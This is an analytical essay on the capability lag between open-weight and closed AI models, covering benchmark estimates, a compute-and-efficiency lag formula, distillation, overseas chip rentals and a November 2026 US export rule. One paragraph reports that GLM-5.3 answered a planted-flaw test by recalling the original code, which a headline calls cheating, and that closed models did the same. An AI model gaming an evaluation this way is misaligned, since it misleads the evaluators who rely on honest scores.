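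Estimates for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched in August 2026, disagree more than those for any other model. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), so it showed no lag on that test. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could. It succeeded in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, so the lag on this comparison was about four months. The Straits Times article reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,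 CAISI's parent body, also estimated a lag of around four months.

Epoch's separate index for cyber ability gives a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 in October 2026 was level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attacks with many dependent stages, and it completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests weren't identical.

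Task length may explain the spread. GLM-5.3 looks best at finding a known flaw and much worse at planning and carrying out an attack over many stages. AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on long ones. These are only a handful of tests, but if the pattern is real, short tests understate how far open-weight models would trail the frontier in a real attack.

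### Public and private tests

The questions in a public benchmark are on the internet, so they can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can deliberately train on similar problems. The owner of a private benchmark keeps the questions secret, which makes both less likely.

The lag can be measured as the time between the first closed model reaching a given benchmark score and the first open-weight model reaching it. This comparison uses 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, with score thresholds usually set every five percentage points. By this measure, in May 2026 open-weight models were about four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. On both kinds the lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and it has grown since.

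The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers train towards public benchmarks more than closed developers do. Epoch AI also suspects this and says its four-month estimate may be too low as a result. Its own visual reasoning test, which consists of questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, gave a lag of about seven months in September 2026, according to its running list.

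Closed models also benefit from having seen the answers. Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source software. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts Irregular reviewed, the model had used code reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original code can see what the testers changed. Irregular had seen closed models do this as well. Such memorisation inflates both open and closed models' scores, but it distorts the measured lag only if one side does it more.

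Private benchmarks, by contrast, make open-weight models look further behind than they are. To keep their questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's servers and rent the model from another hosting company that promises not to keep the data. Such companies sometimes set a model up slightly wrong, so that it gives worse answers than the developer's own copy would, and small faults are hard to notice. Some closed developers have also had more exposure to supposedly private tests, as OpenAI had to FrontierMath. The estimated lag of eight to ten months may therefore be somewhat too high.

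### Do open-weight developers catch up faster each time?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras. They choose benchmarks that people cared about in each era and measure how long an open-weight model took to beat the closed model that began it. Their conclusion seems at odds with a growing lag.

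The first era began with models like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which no open-weight model matched until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, well over a year later. The second began with o1-preview, which an updated R1 passed in May 2025, after 8.5 months. They date the third era, that of agents, from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which Kimi K2.6 passed after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up halves with each era.

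Other measures give different answers from the threshold count even when they cover the same models. R1 crossed several of o1-preview's thresholds after four months, but it was still 12 points short on the SemiAnalysis composite until the May update closed the gap.

More importantly, SemiAnalysis follows one closed model per era, while the threshold count includes every level that open-weight models later reached. Suppose a closed developer releases a new kind of model in January and a much better version in March. An open-weight developer matches the January model in May, after four months, but doesn't match the March version until the following January, after ten. Tracking only the first model of each era would record the four-month lag, while tracking every level would record both. The first method could therefore show open-weight models catching up faster than in the previous era, even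 as the second showed the average lag growing.

Something like this seems to have happened. The lag was shortest when R1 came out, four months after o1-preview started a new era. Google and OpenAI then advanced the frontier with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and announced Mythos Preview.

The halving is based on only three eras and depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, and open-weight models took six months to pass it. If the third era had started with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time would have fallen from 8.5 months to six, which is less than a halving. Closed developers have also been releasing models faster, every 51 days on average in the third era compared with every 120 in the second. Measured in releases, the gap grew from about two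 models to nearly three, even though it shrank from 8.5 months to 4.8.

The time to match a breakthrough is arguably the more useful of the two measures for estimating when a particular new ability will appear in a downloadable model. But the SemiAnalysis benchmarks are largely public, and Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that developers can easily train towards such tests. They still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their composite.

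### Models the public hasn't seen

All these measurements start from the date a closed developer released or announced a model, but the company's own staff may have had it much earlier. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Cloutier and colleagues point out that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February, as they assume for the sake of argument, it released Fable 5, the related model for the general public, 114 days later.

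Epoch can only rate models with enough public benchmark results, so a stronger model that a company keeps private doesn't count towards the frontier.

Counting from the end of training would therefore lengthen the lag, possibly by months. Open-weight developers also hold models back, which offsets part of the increase. Z.ai, for example, delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. The right starting point depends on what the lag is used for. Outside defenders can't use a closed model to fix their software while only its developer's staff can use it, so their head start begins when they get access.

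### Up to nine months?

The longest recent estimate in the press is from late November 2026, when Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* said that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and predicts that tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation will lengthen the lag. It reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, but gives no calculation for the nine-month figure. It also cites Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in "intelligence", although Epoch measured only cyber ability. Nine months is well within the range that private benchmarks already showed in May, so the figure may be right, but it is a guess about the future rather than a measurement.

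The article's scores are more reliable. On the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. In July, Kimi K3 was third on that index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the change since then is real, because American companies have released much stronger models. Some of it is because Artificial Analysis changed its method and added tests on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. Converting the 18-point gap into months would require finding when a closed model first reached 47 under the new method.

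## How a shortage of chips slows a developer who is catching up

A developer with too few chips can still reach the frontier's current level eventually, because its stock of chips keeps growing and better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. If compute were the only difference between two developers, a short calculation would give the lag.

### The lag from compute alone

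Suppose a model's ability depends only on effective compute, which is its physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles the efficiency. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better training data.

Say that physical compute grows g-fold a year for both developers, and that efficiency grows k-fold a year for both. Effective compute then grows by a factor of g × k each year. The follower has a fraction f of the leader's compute, and is now where the leader was L years ago, when the leader's effective compute was smaller by a factor of (g × k)^L. So f = 1 ÷ (g × k)^L, and taking logarithms gives:

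L = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g × k)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by about ten months if chips grow fivefold and efficiency grows threefold each year (ln 10 ÷ ln 15 = 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years).

Fivefold growth is on the high side. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. But fourfold growth lengthens the lag only from ten months to eleven.

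The formula uses the logarithm of the follower's share of the leader's compute, so even very large cuts cause only moderate delays. Halving the share adds three months, whether the follower started with half of the leader's compute or a fiftieth. Cutting the share from a tenth to a hundredth adds ten months.

### One-off cuts and slower growth

Those ten months are a fixed delay. If the follower loses 90% of its chips and its remaining stock then resumes growing as fast as the leader's, it stays 20 months behind.

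If the follower's compute grows more slowly than the leader's, its lag increases every year. Suppose the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, and its stock doubles each year while the leader's grows fivefold. The follower has a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute after one year and about a sixtieth after two. The backward-looking lag rises from 10 months to 14 and then 18, or about four months a year. After two and a half years, slower growth has added as much delay as losing 90% of the chips at the start.

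The forward-looking lag, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, grows even faster, by about half a year every year. The follower's effective compute grows only sixfold a year (2 × 3), so the lag starts at ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 1.3 years, or 15 months. It is 22 months a year later and 28 months a year after that.

A rule that bans chips above a fixed speed can make the follower's delay grow each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, doubles every 1.43 years, or grows 62% a year. If the follower can add chips as quickly as the leader but can't buy faster ones, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's grows 62% a year, and the backward-looking lag lengthens by about two months a year. The lag would stop lengthening if the government raised the limit as chips improved, or if the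 follower could buy equally fast chips at home.

### When ideas don't spread freely

The formula's strongest assumption is that the follower gets every improvement in method as soon as the leader does. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They think methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, when something leaks, or when two teams have the same idea.

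Getting ideas late sets the follower back by less than the delay itself, since methods account for only part of the progress. If the follower learns each method d years late, the lag grows by d × ln k ÷ ln(g × k), which is about 0.4 × d in the worked example. Keeping each method secret for six months therefore adds about two and a half months to the lag. Methods that never get out are more of a problem. If the follower's efficiency only doubled each year while the leader's tripled, the lag would grow by almost two months a year, even if both sides' chips grew at the same rate.

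*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with modest budgets catch up, makes the same simplifying assumption. It acknowledges that proprietary methods could slow followers substantially, but argues that they still catch up in the long run unless shared progress stops completely. This long-run result is little help in predicting the next two years.

The formula also makes three assumptions that are not quite true: that both developers are equally skilled, that they divide their compute in the same way among training, experiments and serving customers, and that each releases its best model.

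### Better methods help the leader too

As Amodei argued after DeepSeek's success, better methods don't make chip restrictions pointless, because the leader benefits from those methods too. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of better methods.

One effect, called the access effect, is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The other, called the performance effect, is that the same budget buys a better model than before.

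GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. But by the time smaller companies could afford GPT-3's abilities, OpenAI was using better methods and spending far more. GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million, about twenty times as much as GPT-3.

In the formula, faster growth in efficiency (a higher k) shortens the lag without changing f. If k were 10 instead of 3, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be seven months behind instead of ten. The leader would still have ten times the effective compute. The lag would be shorter only because each month would contain more progress. A shorter lag therefore needn't mean a smaller difference in what the models can do.

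Pilz and colleagues describe an exception they call a performance ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing, and developers with smaller budgets catch up. Some dangerous tasks may have such a ceiling. Once a model can help with every step an attacker finds difficult, a more capable model adds little, and who can do harm depends only on the access effect.

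James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security described the same two trends to The Cipher Brief. He expects China to remain a fast follower as long as the United States keeps its advantage in compute.

### How quickly does efficiency rise?

Published estimates of k run from about 3 to 60, partly because they measure different things.

The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper finds that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round up to 3. The data cover language models from 2012 to 2023 and leave out post-training, which has since become a large part of developing a model.

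*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a factor of 6 a year. It scores models much as the ECI does, then uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much ability extra compute alone buys. It attributes the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. The result depends heavily on the family used. The oldest suggests a factor of 5 a year and the newest a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The estimate leaves out distilled models, because part of the compute behind them went into training another model.

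The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the smallest training compute used to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index fell between 2023 and 2025. The median result is a factor of 16 a year. Weighting the scores by how informative they seemed gives 57, which the title rounds to 60. For single scores the factor ranges from 2 to about 30,000, and commenters on the paper took this as a sign that the method is unreliable. They also objected that later models are more likely to be trained towards benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which a count of training compute misses. MIRI's overall guess is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

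Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates, finds all of them shaky, and gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to repeat what someone has already done. This may be easier for the follower than it was for the leader, because the follower can distil the leader's model and knows that the result is possible. Frontier progress is the improvement in the world's best model that comes from better methods, and it may be slower.

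The catch-up rate is the right one for calculating the lag. Suppose that L years ago the leader reached a certain level of capability. The compute needed to match that level has since fallen by a factor of k^L, while the leader's own compute has grown by a factor of g^L. A follower with a fraction f of the leader's present compute can just match that level when f = 1 ÷ (g × k)^L, which is the original formula. The formula holds however the efficiency gains came about. A value of 3 for k is therefore probably too low, and even a commenter who thought MIRI's method unreliable agreed. But a catch-up rate includes the benefits of distillation, which the follower would lose if distillation were prevented.

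The table applies the formula to each estimate, with g = 5. The last two columns give the share of the leader's compute that a follower would need in order to be four or eight months behind.

| k | Source | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Share for a four-month lag | Share for an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 10 months | 41% | 16% |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 8 months | 32% | 10% |
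| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 7 months | 27% | 7% |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 6 months | 23% | 5% |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted | 5 months | 15% | 2% |

A twentyfold disagreement about k only halves the lag, from ten months to five. It has a much larger effect on the implied share.

### How much compute do Chinese developers have?

With k = 3, the widely quoted four-month lag implies that the best open-weight developer has about 40% of the leader's compute. Nobody outside these companies knows the real share, but 40% is hard to reconcile with the estimates for China as a whole.

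Researchers count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, Anthropic had significantly fewer, though probably still over a million.

The estimates for all of China are not much larger than OpenAI's figure alone. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. The world total was above 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), so China's share was roughly 800,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers had brought in another 290,000 to 1.6 million by then.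 The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which puts the total near 2 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much compute Chinese users need and got about 2.8 million. A colleague who had counted supply instead got nearly the same number, and the two didn't compare notes until they had finished. The author admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

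A single Chinese developer would need almost 700,000 H100-equivalents to have 40% of OpenAI's compute. That is between a quarter and a third of the AI compute in China, which Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and many other companies have to share. Reaching 40% of Anthropic's compute would take at least 400,000, which is also implausible for a start-up.

Lin Junyang, as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American advantage in computing power at one to two orders of magnitude, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. China would then have between a hundredth and a tenth of the American amount. The gap in capital spending is smaller. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) reports that China's major internet platforms invested about $57 billion in 2025, against roughly $400 billion by the big, mostly American,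 cloud companies. That is about 14%, though it compares two industries rather than individual AI developers.

A tenth seems a reasonable guess for the best-supplied Chinese developers, but it may be too high for smaller ones. That fraction is probably falling. Epoch AI says China's share of the world total has decreased over time, and its *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that the share held by the five largest American cloud companies rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Chinese developers therefore look more like the follower whose chip supply grows too slowly than the one that suffered a single cut.

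DeepSeek provides a rough check on the formula. At the start of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of nearly 400,000 H100s. Even if each of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips had been as fast as an H100, DeepSeek would have had only 13% of OpenAI's computing power. For that share, the formula with k = 3 gives a lag of nine months. This fits Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months for DeepSeek's main model, but not R1's lag of four months.

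### What could explain a lag of only four months

If the follower really has a tenth of the leader's compute and is only four months behind, k would have to be 200, the top of MIRI's range. Some other explanation is more likely.

First, the four-month lag may be too short, for the reasons given earlier. Epoch AI's stricter rule gave a lag of six months, and private benchmarks gave eight to ten. With k = 3, a lag of eight to ten months implies a compute share of 10% to 16%, close to the estimates of actual compute. A six-month lag with a tenth of the compute requires k = 20, which is MIRI's overall guess. A lag longer than four months would therefore leave little of the mismatch with the compute estimates to explain.

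A follower may also divide its compute differently from the leader. OpenAI spent about half of its compute in 2025 on serving customers, and a company with fewer customers can put a larger share of its chips into research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments. A follower can skip many of those because it can see from the leader's products which directions worked. If a developer has a tenth of the leader's total compute but puts twice the share into training its main model, it has a fifth of the leader's training compute, and the lag falls from ten months to seven.

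But the same Epoch AI essay argues that the companies with the most compute probably also have the best researchers. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Differences in talent would make the real lag longer than the formula predicts, so the other explanations have to offset that too.

Finally, Chinese developers can add to the compute they have at home by renting chips abroad and by distillation.

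### Does a shortage also slow the search for better methods?

In the analysis so far, k does not depend on chips. If Anthropic is right that searching for better methods takes a lot of compute, a chip shortage would also reduce the follower's own contribution to k, and the follower would depend more on whatever the leader leaked.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked at 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3. Barnett used the original paper for each one to work out how much compute the reported experiments took. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can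 check without training a whole model, although some need many chips at once.

Barnett found that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half of the 36, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips.

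That seems right for the innovations in this catalogue. The experiments behind multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for reducing the memory that long texts take up, were among the more compute-intensive, at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Ten thousand H200s, about as many as several Chinese internet companies each obtained in 2026, could repeat them in eleven hours.

But the catalogue counts only reported experiments, which leaves out many failed attempts. It also treats every innovation as equally important, so it can't show whether the half that a compute cap would still allow is the valuable half. It covers only open models and excludes post-training. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. That is still only about a hundredth of a frontier training run, so a limit would have to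 be far tighter than today's shortage to stop such research outright.

A more serious objection is that a method can take little compute to discover and still need a great deal of compute to be of much use. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from the estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took small language models, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient.

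They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolate that the advantage was several hundredfold at the scale of 2023 training runs. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (measured in logarithms) to two changes, the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training data. Both changes produce larger efficiency gains for developers with more compute.

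If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is old ideas yielding larger gains as training runs grow. They infer that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that some good methods may look unimpressive in small tests, so a developer with few chips could discard them.

Taken to the extreme, this would mean that all improvement has come through scale, and k in the lag formula would be 1. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then be 17 months behind. Every measured lag for the best open-weight models is well below that, so a lot of improvement must be reaching Chinese developers by some route other than scale.

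Better data is a likely source of progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares models and datasets from 2019 with later ones and finds that data made more difference than model design, though it warns against a simple reading of that result. Epoch AI also thinks data explains much of the recent progress, because models improved during a year when training compute barely grew. It adds that the largest LSTMs in the experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusions about modern training runs require extrapolating very far.

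Even if past gains did depend on scale, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that this may be because researchers expected to keep getting more compute and so developed methods that work best at large scale. Barnett similarly expects that researchers under a strict cap would run smaller experiments, give up on bad ideas sooner and look for methods that work well with little compute. This is a more modest version of the claim that scarcity makes engineers inventive. Chinese developers might find about as many improvements as before, but different ones, and the leader could also use any they published.

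## Distillation, rented chips and the US rule of November 2026

Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than the number of chips in China would suggest, perhaps partly because they can make up for the chips they can't import. They can train on the answers of stronger models (distillation), rent chips in other countries, or use Chinese-made chips. In the autumn of 2026, American AI companies were making distillation harder and the US government restricted the rentals. Because the two efforts overlapped, it is hard to separate their effects.

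### What distillation can transfer

A developer distils a model through its paid service by sending it many questions, keeping the good answers and training its own model to produce similar ones. A frontier model learns to solve hard problems partly by trying them repeatedly and getting feedback, and many of the attempts fail. A developer that copies the successful attempts saves the compute needed to find them.

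DeepSeek compared the two routes in its January 2025 paper on R1. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba by trial and error and another on R1's answers, including the written-out reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the first copy scored 47%, the second 73% and R1 itself 80%. Training on R1's answers was also cheaper than trial and error.

DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning because it owned the model. OpenAI and Anthropic generally show customers at most a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders have less to copy.

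A weak model also gains little from a strong teacher. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the results about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had barely improved on most tests, except where the copied answers covered the task well. They had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Starting from a larger model helped more than training on more answers. So a developer that relies on distillation still needs a strong pre-trained model of its own, and training one takes a large cluster of chips.

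A rough calculation suggests that training on distilled text takes a small fraction of the compute of a frontier training run. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Reuters, in The Business Times, 26 November). If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), that makes 400 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pre-train its V3 model. Training a model that uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token on all 400 billion would take about 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of a frontier run. Both the exchange length and the model size are guesses, and records of agent work can be much longer, but even ten times as much text would take only about a hundredth of a frontier run.

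Distillation can therefore replace a good deal of post-training and very little pre-training. Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA in an article from 3 December that he expects defences against distillation to affect Chinese labs sooner than limits on rented compute, because those labs use distilled data in post-training for intermediate releases. Limits on rented compute would mainly affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagships. Distillation still matters, because SemiAnalysis projected that post-training, which a follower can partly copy, would take more than half of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by late 2026.

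Distillation alone rarely produces a model better than the one it copies. A developer also can't start until it has access to that model, so distillation would stop helping with the newest abilities if companies kept their best models to themselves.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

Anthropic attributed the 200 million exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to VOA, OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and traced some of that activity to people with ties to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

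The number of exchanges doesn't settle this, because a company can see what its customers asked and often work out who they were, but not what went into a competitor's training data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on them. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a new architecture could have made pre-training cheaper while copied answers improved post-training.

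Some evidence comes from outside the American labs. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese scientific papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*. The practice is therefore probably common, but this is only weak evidence about whether Kimi K3 was trained that way.

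An unnamed person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. If this is true, good defences at two companies mostly shift the copying to other companies' models, making it somewhat slower or the results somewhat worse. To stop distillation, every company that sells a strong enough model would have to defend it.

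### Chips in other countries

For years American controls dealt mainly with where chips went and who received them. On 31 May 2026 BIS clarified that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips even if it is in another country (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). But a Chinese developer could still rent time on someone else's chips in Malaysia or elsewhere by sending its code and data over the internet. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that this let China use American technology through the cloud, and that the House passed his bill to cover it.

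Rented chips seem to have mattered a lot for at least one leading model. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips. Nobody has published a reliable total for these rentals. Counts of chips owned by Chinese companies exclude rented ones, so Moonshot may have had considerably more compute than its share of China's stock suggests.

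Moonshot scrapped a $150 million agreement to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre, according to The Business Times, which cites a report by The Information. A well-funded start-up can raise that much, and at an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, it would rent about 4,300 chips for a year. Running at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, enough for a frontier training run.

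Smuggling is the other way to get foreign chips. Typically, a company in a third country buys the chips legally and they end up in China. Estimates of how many have reached China vary too widely to tell whether smuggling matters more than renting. Newer chips get through too. Investigators recently found some of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in a data centre that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

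Rentals are easier to police than smuggling. The company that rents out the chips usually wants to buy more of them, so it has a lot to lose from breaking American rules. Once smuggled chips are inside China, the US government has no comparable hold over the people who use them.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best training chip in 2025, does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each do about 990 trillion, and its Blackwell-generation B200 does about 2,250 trillion. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips. One of its systems joins 384 chips and is faster in total than Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips, but it uses about four times as much electricity.

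Electricity is plentiful in China, so Huawei's bigger problem is making enough chips. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They use older machines, which need more steps per chip and produce more faulty chips. They are also short of the fast memory that AI chips need, most of which comes from South Korea.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. If all of them had been 910Cs, they would have matched the computing power of 160,000 H100s, about a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of the year. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, and some independent estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of parts made in Taiwan.

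Huawei's newer chips don't obviously close the gap. Its September 2025 roadmap lists its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, at 10^15 8-bit operations a second, half as many as an H100. In the analysis Anthropic cites, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia in total output in 2027.

Training a large model also puts more strain on the chips than running one. Thousands of chips have to exchange results continuously for weeks, and a fault in one can interrupt the whole run. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model because training had failed on Huawei chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). By February 2026 Z.ai had reportedly trained GLM-5 on domestic chips alone, so the problems can be overcome. Triolo thinks the open question is whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the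 performance leading Western developers achieve.

### What the November rule requires

The rule BIS put into force on 19 November 2026 restricts the chips used for rentals, because American export law does not directly cover the rental contract. Under that law, controlled chips stay controlled after they are sold, and putting them to a new use can count as a transfer that needs permission. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. An owner whose chips are already installed needs a licence before it starts giving Chinese companies access above that amount (National Law Review, 2026).

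BIS measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule's threshold is a TPP of 12 million, which is about 750 H100s or, according to KIberblick, about 330 B200s.

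The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by spreading one large cluster over several buildings. Data centres are linked if a network connects them so that they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Common ownership alone doesn't make two sites linked, according to the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026).

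AnJie Broad also thinks it is unclear whether the 12 million applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. If it applies to each customer, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from the same operator without a licence; otherwise they would have to share about 750. American lawyers seem to lean towards the per-customer reading. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track how much computing power they allocate to each customer group.

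The rule also covers anyone who trains a model for a Chinese company, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by having a foreign company do the training. Suppliers have to find out who owns a data centre's customers. If the data centre doesn't provide that information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, but not anything that generates text, images or software.

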